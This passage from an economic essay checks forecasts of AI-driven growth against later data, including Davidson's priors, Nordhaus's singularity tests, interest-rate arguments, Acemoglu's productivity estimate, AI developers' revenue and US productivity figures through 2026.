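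Davidson also adjusted Roodman's curve because it didn't match recent growth. His version still tends to accelerate but starts from actual growth of about 3.5% a year. This delays explosive growth by about 40 years, moving the median first year of 30% growth from 2043 in Roodman's model to the 2080s. Davidson thinks such a curve is reliable only if AI can replace workers, so it can't be used to predict when such AI will arrive.

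### A forecast from the length of the search

In a separate report, *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) asked how likely artificial general intelligence should seem to someone who knew only how long researchers had been trying to build it. He treated AI research since the Dartmouth workshop of 1956 as a series of trials, each of which could have succeeded. Nobody knows the chance of success in each trial, so every failure lowers the estimate of it a little.

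In a simple version, each calendar year is one trial and the assumed chance of success in the first year is 1 in 300. Under the usual updating rule, the chance of success in the next year after n failures is 1 / (300 + n). After 64 failures, by the end of 2020, it was 1 in 364. The chance of at least one success in the following 16 years is 1 − 363/379, or about 4%.

The result depends most on the first-year probability. If it is 1 in 2, the same calculation gives 20%, but that would mean the field's founders had an even chance of succeeding in their first year. A reader commenting on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines* thought a "first trial" made no sense and called the framework useless.

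Counting calendar years also doesn't account for the field's growth, so Davidson tried defining trials by researcher-years and by the compute used to develop AI. He combined all three definitions and reached a central estimate of an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with plausible alternatives from 1% to 18%. Cotra had estimated a 15% chance of transformative AI by the same year.

This forecast is hard to score before 2036, and it was not meant to include everything a forecaster knows. In the calendar-year version, six more years without AGI lower the annual chance from 1 in 364 to 1 in 370, and GPT-4 and benchmark results have no effect on that chance. The forecast is useful as a starting point and as a reply to people who think any near date is absurd. But a forecaster who stayed close to 8% would have missed the surge in language models.

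### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), first circulated in 2015, the economist William Nordhaus used growth theory to set out signs that would precede a takeoff. He defined a singularity as a sharp acceleration in growth driven by computing, and counted it as having arrived once annual growth passes 20%.

His argument depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily buyers or producers switch from one thing to another when relative prices change. If computing keeps getting cheaper and the elasticity is above 1, firms switch to it so readily that it makes up a growing share of their costs. If the elasticity is below 1, that share shrinks, and the parts of the economy that computers cannot improve determine growth.

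The growth equation in simple form is:

output growth = s × (growth of capital + improvement in capital) + (1 − s) × growth of labour

Here s is the share of income that goes to information capital, such as computers and software, and labour stands for everything else. When s is small, rapid progress in computing has little effect on overall growth. In Nordhaus's simulation, capital improves by 10% a year, the number of workers stays constant and the elasticity is 1.25. Growth speeds up very slowly at first and becomes explosive after about 70 years, although the rate of invention never changes. By year 80, wages are rising at 200% a year, even as labour's share of income shrinks towards zero.

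He tested the idea on American data up to about 2014. One test concerned consumers and six concerned production.

| If a singularity were approaching | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Consumers would spend a growing share on goods whose prices fall fastest | Spending moved slightly the other way, lowering growth by up to 0.1 points a year | Negative |
| Productivity growth would rise | Productivity growth averaged 1.3% a year after 1949, and slightly less after 1990 | Negative |
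| Capital's share of income would rise towards 100% | It rose by up to about 0.5 points a year after 2000 | Positive, about 2100 |
| Capital would get cheaper, relative to wages, at an increasing rate | The fall slowed from 1.5% a year in the 1990s to 0.5% after 2000 | Negative |
| Capital would grow much faster than output | It grew slightly more slowly | Negative |
| Information capital would take over the capital stock | Intellectual property rose from 2.8% of the stock in 1960 to 6.4% in 2012 | Positive, more than 100 years away |
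| Wage growth would rise | It fell from 2.0% a year in the 1990s to 1.1% after 2000 | Negative |

Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* emphasised that four of the six production tests had the opposite sign to the one predicted. Nordhaus also considered whether official statistics had missed large gains from free online services. He estimated that time spent on the internet brought unmeasured benefits worth about 0.7% of GDP, which would have added only 0.04 percentage points a year to growth since 1995.

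The tests are limited because they look for signs of a new technology in slow-moving national data, and those with positive results extend linear trends for a century. A commenter on *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum post about the paper, took the tests as evidence against an early singularity but still gave it a meaningful probability.

World growth is still about 3% a year. American workers' share of business income fell to just under 54% in late 2025, the lowest since official records began in 1947, leaving about 46% for capital. At Nordhaus's rate of 0.47 points a year, capital's share would reach 80% in the late 2090s. Growth takes off at that level in his simulation, so the test is still positive and still points to a takeoff around 2100. Labour's share began falling long before language models appeared, so AI cannot be the main cause.

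Investment in computing has changed far more. Epoch AI estimates, as earlier sections reported, that the computing power of AI chips sold has grown about 2.5-fold a year and that performance per dollar has improved by 49% a year, which implies that spending on these chips has grown by almost 70% a year. The world's stock at the end of 2025, equivalent to about 12 million H100s, would have cost about $600 billion at the price of Amazon's New Carlisle site. Even if all those chips were in America, they and their data centres would make up just under 1% of the US private capital stock, which is worth more than two years of the country's output.

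That share is small, but it is nearly twice the 0.5% that Nordhaus measured for all computers in 2012. His straight-line method would still put a takeover more than a century away. If the value of AI data centres kept growing by 70% a year and the rest of the capital stock stayed the same size, they would reach 80% of the total in about 11 years. Nobody could pay for that at anything like present output, so the 11-year estimate is no better as a forecast. But Nordhaus's distant date depends on assuming slow, steady growth in information capital, the one series that has clearly broken from its old trend.

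### The interest-rate argument

Unlike growth statistics, which describe the past, long-term bond prices depend on what investors expect. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) used real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates to infer when investors expect transformative AI.

They considered two possibilities. If AI makes everyone much richer, people have less reason to save for the future, because an extra dollar will be worth less to them then. If AI might kill everyone, people again have less reason to save. In both cases lenders demand a higher real rate. A standard equation from economics captures the logic:

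real rate = impatience + θ × expected growth + yearly chance of extinction

Here θ measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer. If impatience is 1% a year, θ is 1 and growth is 2%, the real rate is 3%. Growth of 30% a year, if certain, would raise it to 31%. In a post published before the paper, Chow and colleagues observed that real rates on 30- to 50-year debt were low and concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in that period or investors were badly underestimating it. If investors were wrong, anyone who knew better could profit by borrowing at a low fixed rate.

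The argument weakens when investors are unsure about AI. Suppose they give a probability p that within 30 years growth will explode or humanity will die out. A dollar repaid in year 30 would be worth almost nothing to them in either case, so they would pay only for the chance that neither happens. The price of a 30-year bond falls by the fraction p, and its yield rises by −ln(1 − p) / 30. The yield rises by 0.35 percentage points if p is 10%, about 1 point if p is 25%, and 2.3 points if p is 50%. Low rates are therefore strong evidence that investors are not confident of a takeoff, but weak evidence about whether they give it a 5% or a 20% chance.

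Several objections to the argument that transformative AI would raise interest rates concern how much people would save. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that "economic growth" can mean different things. If it means more of the same goods, an extra dollar becomes less valuable to people. But if AI brings new goods, such as cures for diseases that are now untreatable, people may want to save more to buy them. People also have a reason to save if they expect machines to replace them at work, or if most of the gains go to a few owners of AI companies. *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025) restates the argument as a claim about people "on average across the economy", but an average can rise steeply while most savers gain little.

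The extinction half of the argument is less convincing. Someone who expects the world to end in 20 years can borrow and spend, but they still have to repay the debt if it doesn't, so a cautious person would plan for the futures in which they survive. Lenders would also have to change their behaviour, and few pension funds consider the risk of extinction when they buy bonds.

The real yield on 30-year US government bonds has risen since Chow and colleagues published their post, from about 1.5% in January 2023 to about 2.5% in 2025. If AI were the only cause, the rise would imply that investors' estimate of the chance of a takeoff within 30 years had gone from zero to about 26%. AI is very unlikely to be the only cause, because governments have also borrowed heavily and central banks have raised rates to fight inflation. The argument predicts that yields will rise as belief in AI grows, but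 near-certainty of a takeoff would produce a much larger rise than one point. Nobody can separate AI's effect from the other causes with this evidence alone.

If many investors expected AGI soon, they would probably expect faster growth within a few years of its arrival. On the Metaculus question *How many years before (or after) AGI is developed*, 63 forecasters estimated that the first year of 25% world growth would come about four years after AGI. Forecasters on the same site expected the first general AI system in the early 2030s, so on these forecasts the growth would come well within the term of a 30-year bond.

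### What ordinary growth can rule out

Growth of 3% is evidence against forecasts of a takeoff by now, including Roodman's smooth curve and the lowest of Cotra's anchors. It is much weaker evidence about forecasts of a takeoff in the 2030s or later. Someone who expected a takeoff in 2040 and someone who expected none would both have predicted ordinary growth for 2026, so the likelihood ratio between those two views is close to 1.

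In Nordhaus's equation, the early signs of a takeoff can be faint. If information capital earns 4% of income and its effective quantity grows by 12% a year, it contributes about 0.5 points to annual growth. With an elasticity of substitution of 1.25, its share of income rises to about 5% after ten years and its contribution to 0.6 points. Recessions and recoveries move growth by far more than that 0.1-point increase. Growth also accelerates late in Davidson's 2023 model.

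Davidson expected signs of a takeoff to appear first in the economic value of machine learning, then in figures for the whole computing sector, then in national productivity and wages, and finally in GDP. In Britain, manufacturing grew much faster than the rest of the economy before the industrial revolution noticeably affected total output. He thought Nordhaus's results made explosive growth by 2040 less likely but hardly changed its probability between 2050 and 2100.

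GDP could give little warning of a takeoff. If a sector making up 1% of the economy doubles every year while everything else grows by 3%, total growth is 4% in the first year and nearly 7% in the third, and it passes 30% in the seventh. Most fast-growing sectors stop raising total growth long before that, either because customers have bought enough or because the price falls faster than the quantity rises. A sector can double its output and still take a smaller share of spending, which is why Nordhaus put so much weight on the elasticity of substitution.

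## Revenue, adoption and productivity against the forecasts

Davidson expected a takeoff to appear first in the value of machine learning and only later in national productivity. By late 2026 there are data on both. Forecasters made predictions about three measures: what AI developers earn, how many people and firms use their products, and how much the economy produces per hour of work. Commentators often mix the three when they say that the economy has been slow to take up AI.

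### Why gains might arrive late

Labour productivity, or output per hour worked, grew by about 1.5% a year in the United States during the 2010s, half its rate in the boom of 1995 to 2004. In an early paper on AI, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson pointed out that this weak growth coincided with astonishing new technology. Some economists saw no puzzle in this, and Brynjolfsson, Benzell and Rock (2020) list their explanations: computers had given productivity a one-time boost before 2004, good ideas were getting harder to develop, and weak investment was making both problems worse.

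Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson proposed a different explanation, the productivity J-curve. A general-purpose technology such as electricity or AI brings benefits only after firms retrain staff and reorganise their work. Accountants record the cost of this reorganisation but do not count the result as output.

Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each produce $100,000 of goods a year, or $10 million in total. One year, ten of them stop making goods and redesign the firm around AI. Measured output falls to $9 million and measured productivity falls by 10%, but the firm has also built a new way of working worth $1 million, so its true output is still $10 million. The next year all 100 workers make goods again and produce $12 million. Measured productivity rises by 33%, while true output rises by 20%. Official figures therefore understate growth at first and overstate it later, which gives the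 productivity curve its J shape.

Syverson reports in *Understanding AI and productivity* that, for earlier technologies, the understatement could last well over a decade and reach a cumulative error of more than 10%. This makes the J-curve hard to score as a forecast, because either weak or strong productivity growth in 2026 would fit it. A reader of Syverson's article also questioned the curve's smooth shape. The reader expected a long flat stretch and then a jump, because factories gained almost nothing from electric motors until their owners replaced the old power system and rebuilt the plant around the new one.

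### A bet on the 2020s

Brynjolfsson has also bet the economist Robert Gordon $400 that productivity in American private business outside farming would grow by more than 1.8% a year on average from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029. He told Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025) that the bet is more about reputation than money.

Gordon thought the slow growth of recent decades was not temporary and might even be the long-run norm, since there had been little growth before 1800. According to *The coming productivity growth* (2021), he accepted that the pandemic would help a little by pushing firms to digitise. He also noted that growth had averaged only 1.1% a year in the 2010s, so it would have to rise by more than 60% for Brynjolfsson to be right.

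Brynjolfsson could cite a study of customer service agents whose productivity rose by up to 34% when they used a language model. Such results are weak evidence about a whole economy. Customer service representatives are roughly 2% of American workers, so if all of them became 34% more productive, national productivity would get a one-time boost of about 0.7%, or less if the workers are weighted by pay. To win the bet, Brynjolfsson needs a gain of that size every year of the decade, on top of Gordon's 1.1%.

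### Acemoglu's calculation and its rivals

In 2023 economists at Goldman Sachs estimated that generative AI (models that produce text, images or code) could raise annual productivity growth by about 1.5 percentage points for a decade after firms widely adopted it. That would compound to about 16% more output per hour.

Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate, reached a far lower figure in 2024. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets out his inputs. He forecast total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined, in four steps:

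1. AI can affect tasks that make up 20% of GDP.
2. Within ten years, firms will find it profitable to use AI for 23% of those tasks. That leaves 4.6% of the economy.
3. AI cuts the labour cost of these tasks by 27%. Labour is 53.5% of their total cost, so the total cost falls by 14.4%.
4. Saving 14.4% of the cost of 4.6% of the economy raises productivity by 0.66%.

The gain averages 0.07 percentage points a year over the decade. In 2024, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used different inputs in the same formula and got a gain ten times as large. In 2026, Anton Korinek and four co-authors used a similar formula for three scenarios through 2030.

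| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Korinek, modest | Korinek, substantial | Korinek, extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect, share of GDP | 20% | 60% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those done with AI | 23% | 50% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Cost saving | 27% | 40% | 30% | 45% | 80% |
| Labour's share | 53.5% | 57% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Total gain | 0.66% in 10 years | 6.8% in 10 years | 0.7% in 6 years | 3.1% in 6 years | 13.4% in 6 years |
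| Gain per year (points) | 0.07 | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.51 | 2.10 |

Korinek's cost savings are in logarithms, so 80% means that costs fall by 55%.

Aghion and Bunel accept Acemoglu's formula but think AI can affect three times as many tasks, which explains about half of the tenfold gap on a log scale. Most of the rest comes from the share of those tasks they expect firms to automate. Acemoglu took his figure for that share, 23%, from a study of computer vision, which may be a poor guide to language models. But even if firms used AI for every task it could affect, his other inputs would give a productivity gain of 2.9% over ten years, still far below Goldman's figure.

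The bigger weakness is that Acemoglu's inputs describe what AI could do in about 2023. Models have since gone from tasks that take people minutes to tasks that take hours, but the formula keeps the 20% fixed. It also counts only cheaper ways of doing existing work, leaving out new products and faster science. Acemoglu did limit his claim to the tasks that models of the time were meant to perform. For those, he wrote, "it is difficult to arrive at very large macroeconomic gains" (quoted in Wells, 2026, *Will AI Investments Pay Off?*).

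Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, gave a different reason to expect small effects in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They separated progress in AI methods from the development of useful products, and both from changes in how organisations work. They argued that the last of these is limited by how fast people and institutions can change, and is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. They expected it to take decades, as it had with electricity. The objection to Acemoglu's inputs does not apply to this argument, because it does not depend on what models can do.

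Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, expect an explosion in AI's abilities but consider economic growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline and call even that massive. They argue against, among others, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has spoken of 10–15% a year, and Aschenbrenner, who wrote that growth could reach 30% or more.

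### Revenue

Forecasts of developers' revenue are easier to check. In a 2023 discussion with Cotra and Kokotajlo, Ege Erdil described a scenario in which individual AI laboratories might earn around $30 billion a year in ten years' time. In June 2024, Aschenbrenner extrapolated OpenAI's growth to a revenue run rate (current monthly revenue multiplied by twelve) of $100 billion by mid-2026.

The table compares these and two forecasts by Cotra with estimates of what happened. Anthropic's figures come from the company, which was preparing to go public, but quarterly results of this kind are normally unaudited. OpenAI's figures come from unnamed people.

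| Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome | Basis of the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, 2023 | One laboratory earns about $30 billion a year by about 2033 | Anthropic earned about $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026 | Company figure for the third quarter, earlier quarters worked back from growth rates |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | $100 billion run rate by mid-2026 | About $57 billion for Anthropic | Midpoint of two annualised quarters |
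| Cotra, December 2024 | OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at $17 billion combined, annualised, in December 2025 | $30.5 billion | Compiled by the survey's organisers |
| Cotra, January 2026 | The same three at $110 billion in December 2026 | About $118 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic by autumn | Unnamed source for OpenAI, company figure for Anthropic |

*OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (Bloomberg, in The Straits Times, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of about $17 billion for Anthropic and $10 billion for OpenAI. Anthropic's revenue grew by more than 140% in the second quarter and about 47% in the third, which puts it at a little under $5 billion in the first quarter and about $11.6 billion in the second.

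Erdil's forecast was therefore far too low, because a laboratory reached his figure in three years instead of ten. By early 2025 he had said that revenue growth surprised him and had cut his estimate of the time until AI could do every remote job from 40 years to 30. Aschenbrenner's forecast was too high, but he missed by months. If Anthropic had kept growing by 47% a quarter, its annualised revenue would have passed $100 billion in about November 2026.

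In her first forecast, Cotra overestimated scores on nearly every benchmark for 2025 and badly underestimated revenue, the opposite of what people usually expect from AI enthusiasts. She had assumed that revenue would triple. If the survey's starting figure was too low, as she suspected, her revenue forecast was only somewhat too cautious.

Published revenue figures can be badly wrong. In late September, Mills's *Scoop* (2026), an Axios article citing unnamed sources, reported that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) later put it at about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged from two months earlier. The two reports cannot both be right about September, and the lower figure fits the quarterly revenue better. A company that earned $10 billion in the third quarter, with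 its revenue rate growing by half over those three months, would have ended the quarter at an annual rate of about $49 billion.

The two companies also count revenue differently. For example, a developer that sells through a cloud provider could record everything the customer pays or only the share the developer keeps. The combined total in the last row of the table is therefore approximate.

Growth was slowing by the end of the year. OpenAI's quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its own projections, according to EconoTimes, and its revenue had been flat for two months. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) cites a report that OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter, which means it spent about $2.10 for every dollar it earned. Anthropic lost $567 million, about three cents for every dollar it earned.

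### Users and firms

OpenAI told investors that ChatGPT had about 100 million paying customers, or 8.5% of its weekly users. This implies almost 1.2 billion weekly users four years after its release. Uptake has not been slow by this measure, though it counts a person who asks one question a week the same as a programmer who uses the tool all day.

*Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 18% of American firms used AI at the end of 2025, according to a Census Bureau survey. Gowder notes in a summary of Allen's work that the Bureau broadened its question late that year, from AI used in producing goods or services to AI used in any part of the business, so comparing the 18% with earlier figures would overstate growth. Gowder adds that more than 20% of firms expected to use AI in the first half of 2026.

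Other surveys have found much higher adoption. Researchers in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia asked nearly 6,000 senior executives the same questions between November 2025 and January 2026, and 69% of businesses reported using AI, according to American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence*. One likely reason for the gap is that most firms are tiny and the Census figure gives a two-person plumbing firm the same weight as a bank. The 69% is probably closer to the share of workers whose employers use AI at all.

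Neither figure measures how much firms use AI. In *AI, Productivity, and Work*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed executives at typical American firms and called adoption widespread but shallow. Executives thought AI had made their firms more productive, but the measured gains were smaller than those they perceived. The gains also seemed to come mainly from new products and higher demand, which Acemoglu's formula leaves out, rather than from lower costs.

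By early 2025, AI agents could do programming tasks that took experts hours, which was sooner than Cotra had expected. But she had thought an agent that could book flights and restaurants well enough for her to use would come first. She wrote that she had once again overestimated how useful AI would be to people who aren't programmers.

Programming is therefore the best place to look for effects on output, but even there faster work doesn't necessarily mean much more output. Suppose writing code is 40% of the work of producing a software release and AI makes it three times as fast, while review, testing and deciding what to build take as long as before. Each release then takes about 73% of the time it used to, so a team can produce only 36% more of them. The extra releases may also add little value, since people have limited time to try new software.

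### The productivity record

American productivity has grown faster than Gordon expected. According to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026), it grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026 and by 2.1% over the year. Since the end of 2019 it has grown by 2.2% a year, compared with 1.5% from 2007 to 2019.

Productivity growth in a single quarter means little. In August the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) put second-quarter growth at 1.4%, which the bureau later raised to 2.1%. Revisions can also change the longer average, as in March, when the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) raised the rate since 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2% after finding that Americans had worked fewer hours in 2024 and 2025 than it had thought. That correction is about three times as large as the annual gain Acemoglu forecast, so AI's effect would not be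 visible in these figures if his forecast is right or only slightly wrong.

Brynjolfsson is well ahead in the bet. Growth averaged 2.2% a year over the first six and three-quarter years, so Gordon would win only if it averaged less than about 1% a year for the rest of the decade. Even if growth returned to the 1.1% that Gordon cited for the 2010s, the decade's average would be about 1.84%, just enough for Brynjolfsson to win. Another revision could narrow his lead. If it lowered growth so far to 2.0% a year, he would need an average above about 1.4% for the rest of the decade.

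Winning the bet would not show that Brynjolfsson was right about AI, because the bet covers productivity growth from any cause. Syverson, his co-author on the J-curve, thinks the timing is evidence against AI being the only initial cause. Growth picked up in mid-2022, before ChatGPT was released and while spending on AI was still small. The pickup coincided with a burst of new businesses and job changes that began during the pandemic. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), Carollo, Crane and two other Federal Reserve economists also conclude that AI's effect on national productivity has been small so far and that the pickup probably has older causes.

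Others give AI more credit. Brynjolfsson wrote in the Financial Times that the country was moving from an investment phase to a "harvest phase". *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started* includes the remark. Its author and Brynjolfsson co-founded a company that advises firms on AI, so both have an interest in the conclusion. Daniel Rock, who co-wrote the J-curve paper and also co-founded the company, makes a more modest claim in the same article. He thinks the statistics probably reflect the machine learning of the 2010s, and that generative AI is still too new to appear in them. This is compatible with the 2022 date.

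In March 2026, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, the economist Alex Imas took the upward revision to productivity as a sign that the gains found in individual studies were now visible in national data. He had previously written that they were not yet visible. The revision covered years when AI use was spreading, but it came entirely from lower figures for hours worked, with output unchanged, and many things besides AI can reduce working hours.

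Syverson looked for more direct evidence by comparing sectors. If AI were responsible for the faster productivity growth, the speedup should have been largest in the sectors that use AI most, such as information and finance. He found a positive correlation, but it was weak enough to be due to chance. Retail weakens it, because productivity there rose sharply although few retailers use AI. Excluding retail more than doubles the correlation, but Syverson warned that dropping a sector because it doesn't fit is statistically risky.

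In *The AI Moment?*, a speech she gave as president of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Mary Daly (2026) called AI's economic effect uncertain. Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo more bluntly called the payoff "a forecast rather than an observation", in a remark quoted in the Adam Smith Institute's *We don’t believe the productivity numbers about AI*. His description is fair on the evidence to late 2026. It also fits Kokotajlo's 2021 prediction, which he recalled to Collier, that AI would not raise GDP growth in 2026.

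It is too early to judge the larger forecasts. Goldman's forecast of an extra 1.5 points would bring productivity growth to about 3%. Actual growth is well below that, but the decade Goldman's forecast covers starts only after wide adoption. Productivity growth has risen by 0.7 points since the 2010s, which is close to Aghion and Bunel's estimate for AI alone, but it would be a mistake to count this as a success for them, since most of the increase seems to have begun without generative AI.

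### How revenue can soar while productivity barely moves

The simplest reason is that AI revenue is still small relative to the economy. The combined annualised revenue of the leading developers nearly quadrupled, from about $30 billion at the end of 2025 to about $118 billion in autumn 2026. But the increase of $88 billion is less than 0.3% of American GDP, which is roughly $32 trillion, and some of it came from customers abroad.

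The benefit of AI can exceed the revenue from it, because firms buy AI hoping to gain more than it costs. If American firms gained three dollars of output for each extra dollar they spent on AI, the effect could approach 0.8% of GDP, which is large enough to be visible. The productivity data for 2026 neither confirm such a gain nor rule it out.

Much of the spending may also replace other spending. If a firm pays $1 million for AI and cancels $1 million of older software, the AI developer's revenue rises but the economy's output per hour stays about the same. When a firm buys AI as an input, statisticians subtract the cost from the value of the firm's output, so the purchase adds to GDP only through what the developer produces. The firm's productivity rises only if AI lets it produce more or use fewer hours of labor.

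Shallow use has small effects for a similar reason. If a quarter of workers use AI for a tenth of their hours and work 20% faster in those hours, they save about 0.4% of all hours worked. If use built up to that level over three years, it would add 0.14 points a year to productivity growth, which is less than the March revision. This assumes people spend the saved time on other work. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* points out that some estimates rely on this assumption. If someone finishes a report an hour early and goes home but still records a full day, productivity statistics won't capture the gain.

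More than nine in ten of ChatGPT's weekly users pay nothing for it. The Adam Smith Institute argues that free services can even lower measured productivity, because statisticians count the hours of the people who build them but record no sale. Its example is the free phone calls that a few hundred Facebook engineers provided to billions of people. This is true in principle, but it cannot explain much unless the unmeasured benefit grows quickly each year. Nordhaus's allowance for free internet services, for example, barely changed his figure for annual growth.

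Data centre construction makes productivity figures harder to interpret because it raises output now, before the centres have helped anyone work faster. Carollo and colleagues describe a surge in this investment large enough to raise memory chip prices and contribute to inflation. They expect productivity to rise further as firms learn to use what is being built. If the J-curve is right, firms are also spending on reorganisation that is not counted as output, and measured productivity in 2026 understates actual productivity.

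If the leading developers' revenue tripled again in 2027, it would rise by about $236 billion, or 0.7% of American GDP. That is as large as the whole pickup in annual productivity growth since the 2010s, so economists could much more easily detect an effect on national output if the products were worth what customers paid for them.
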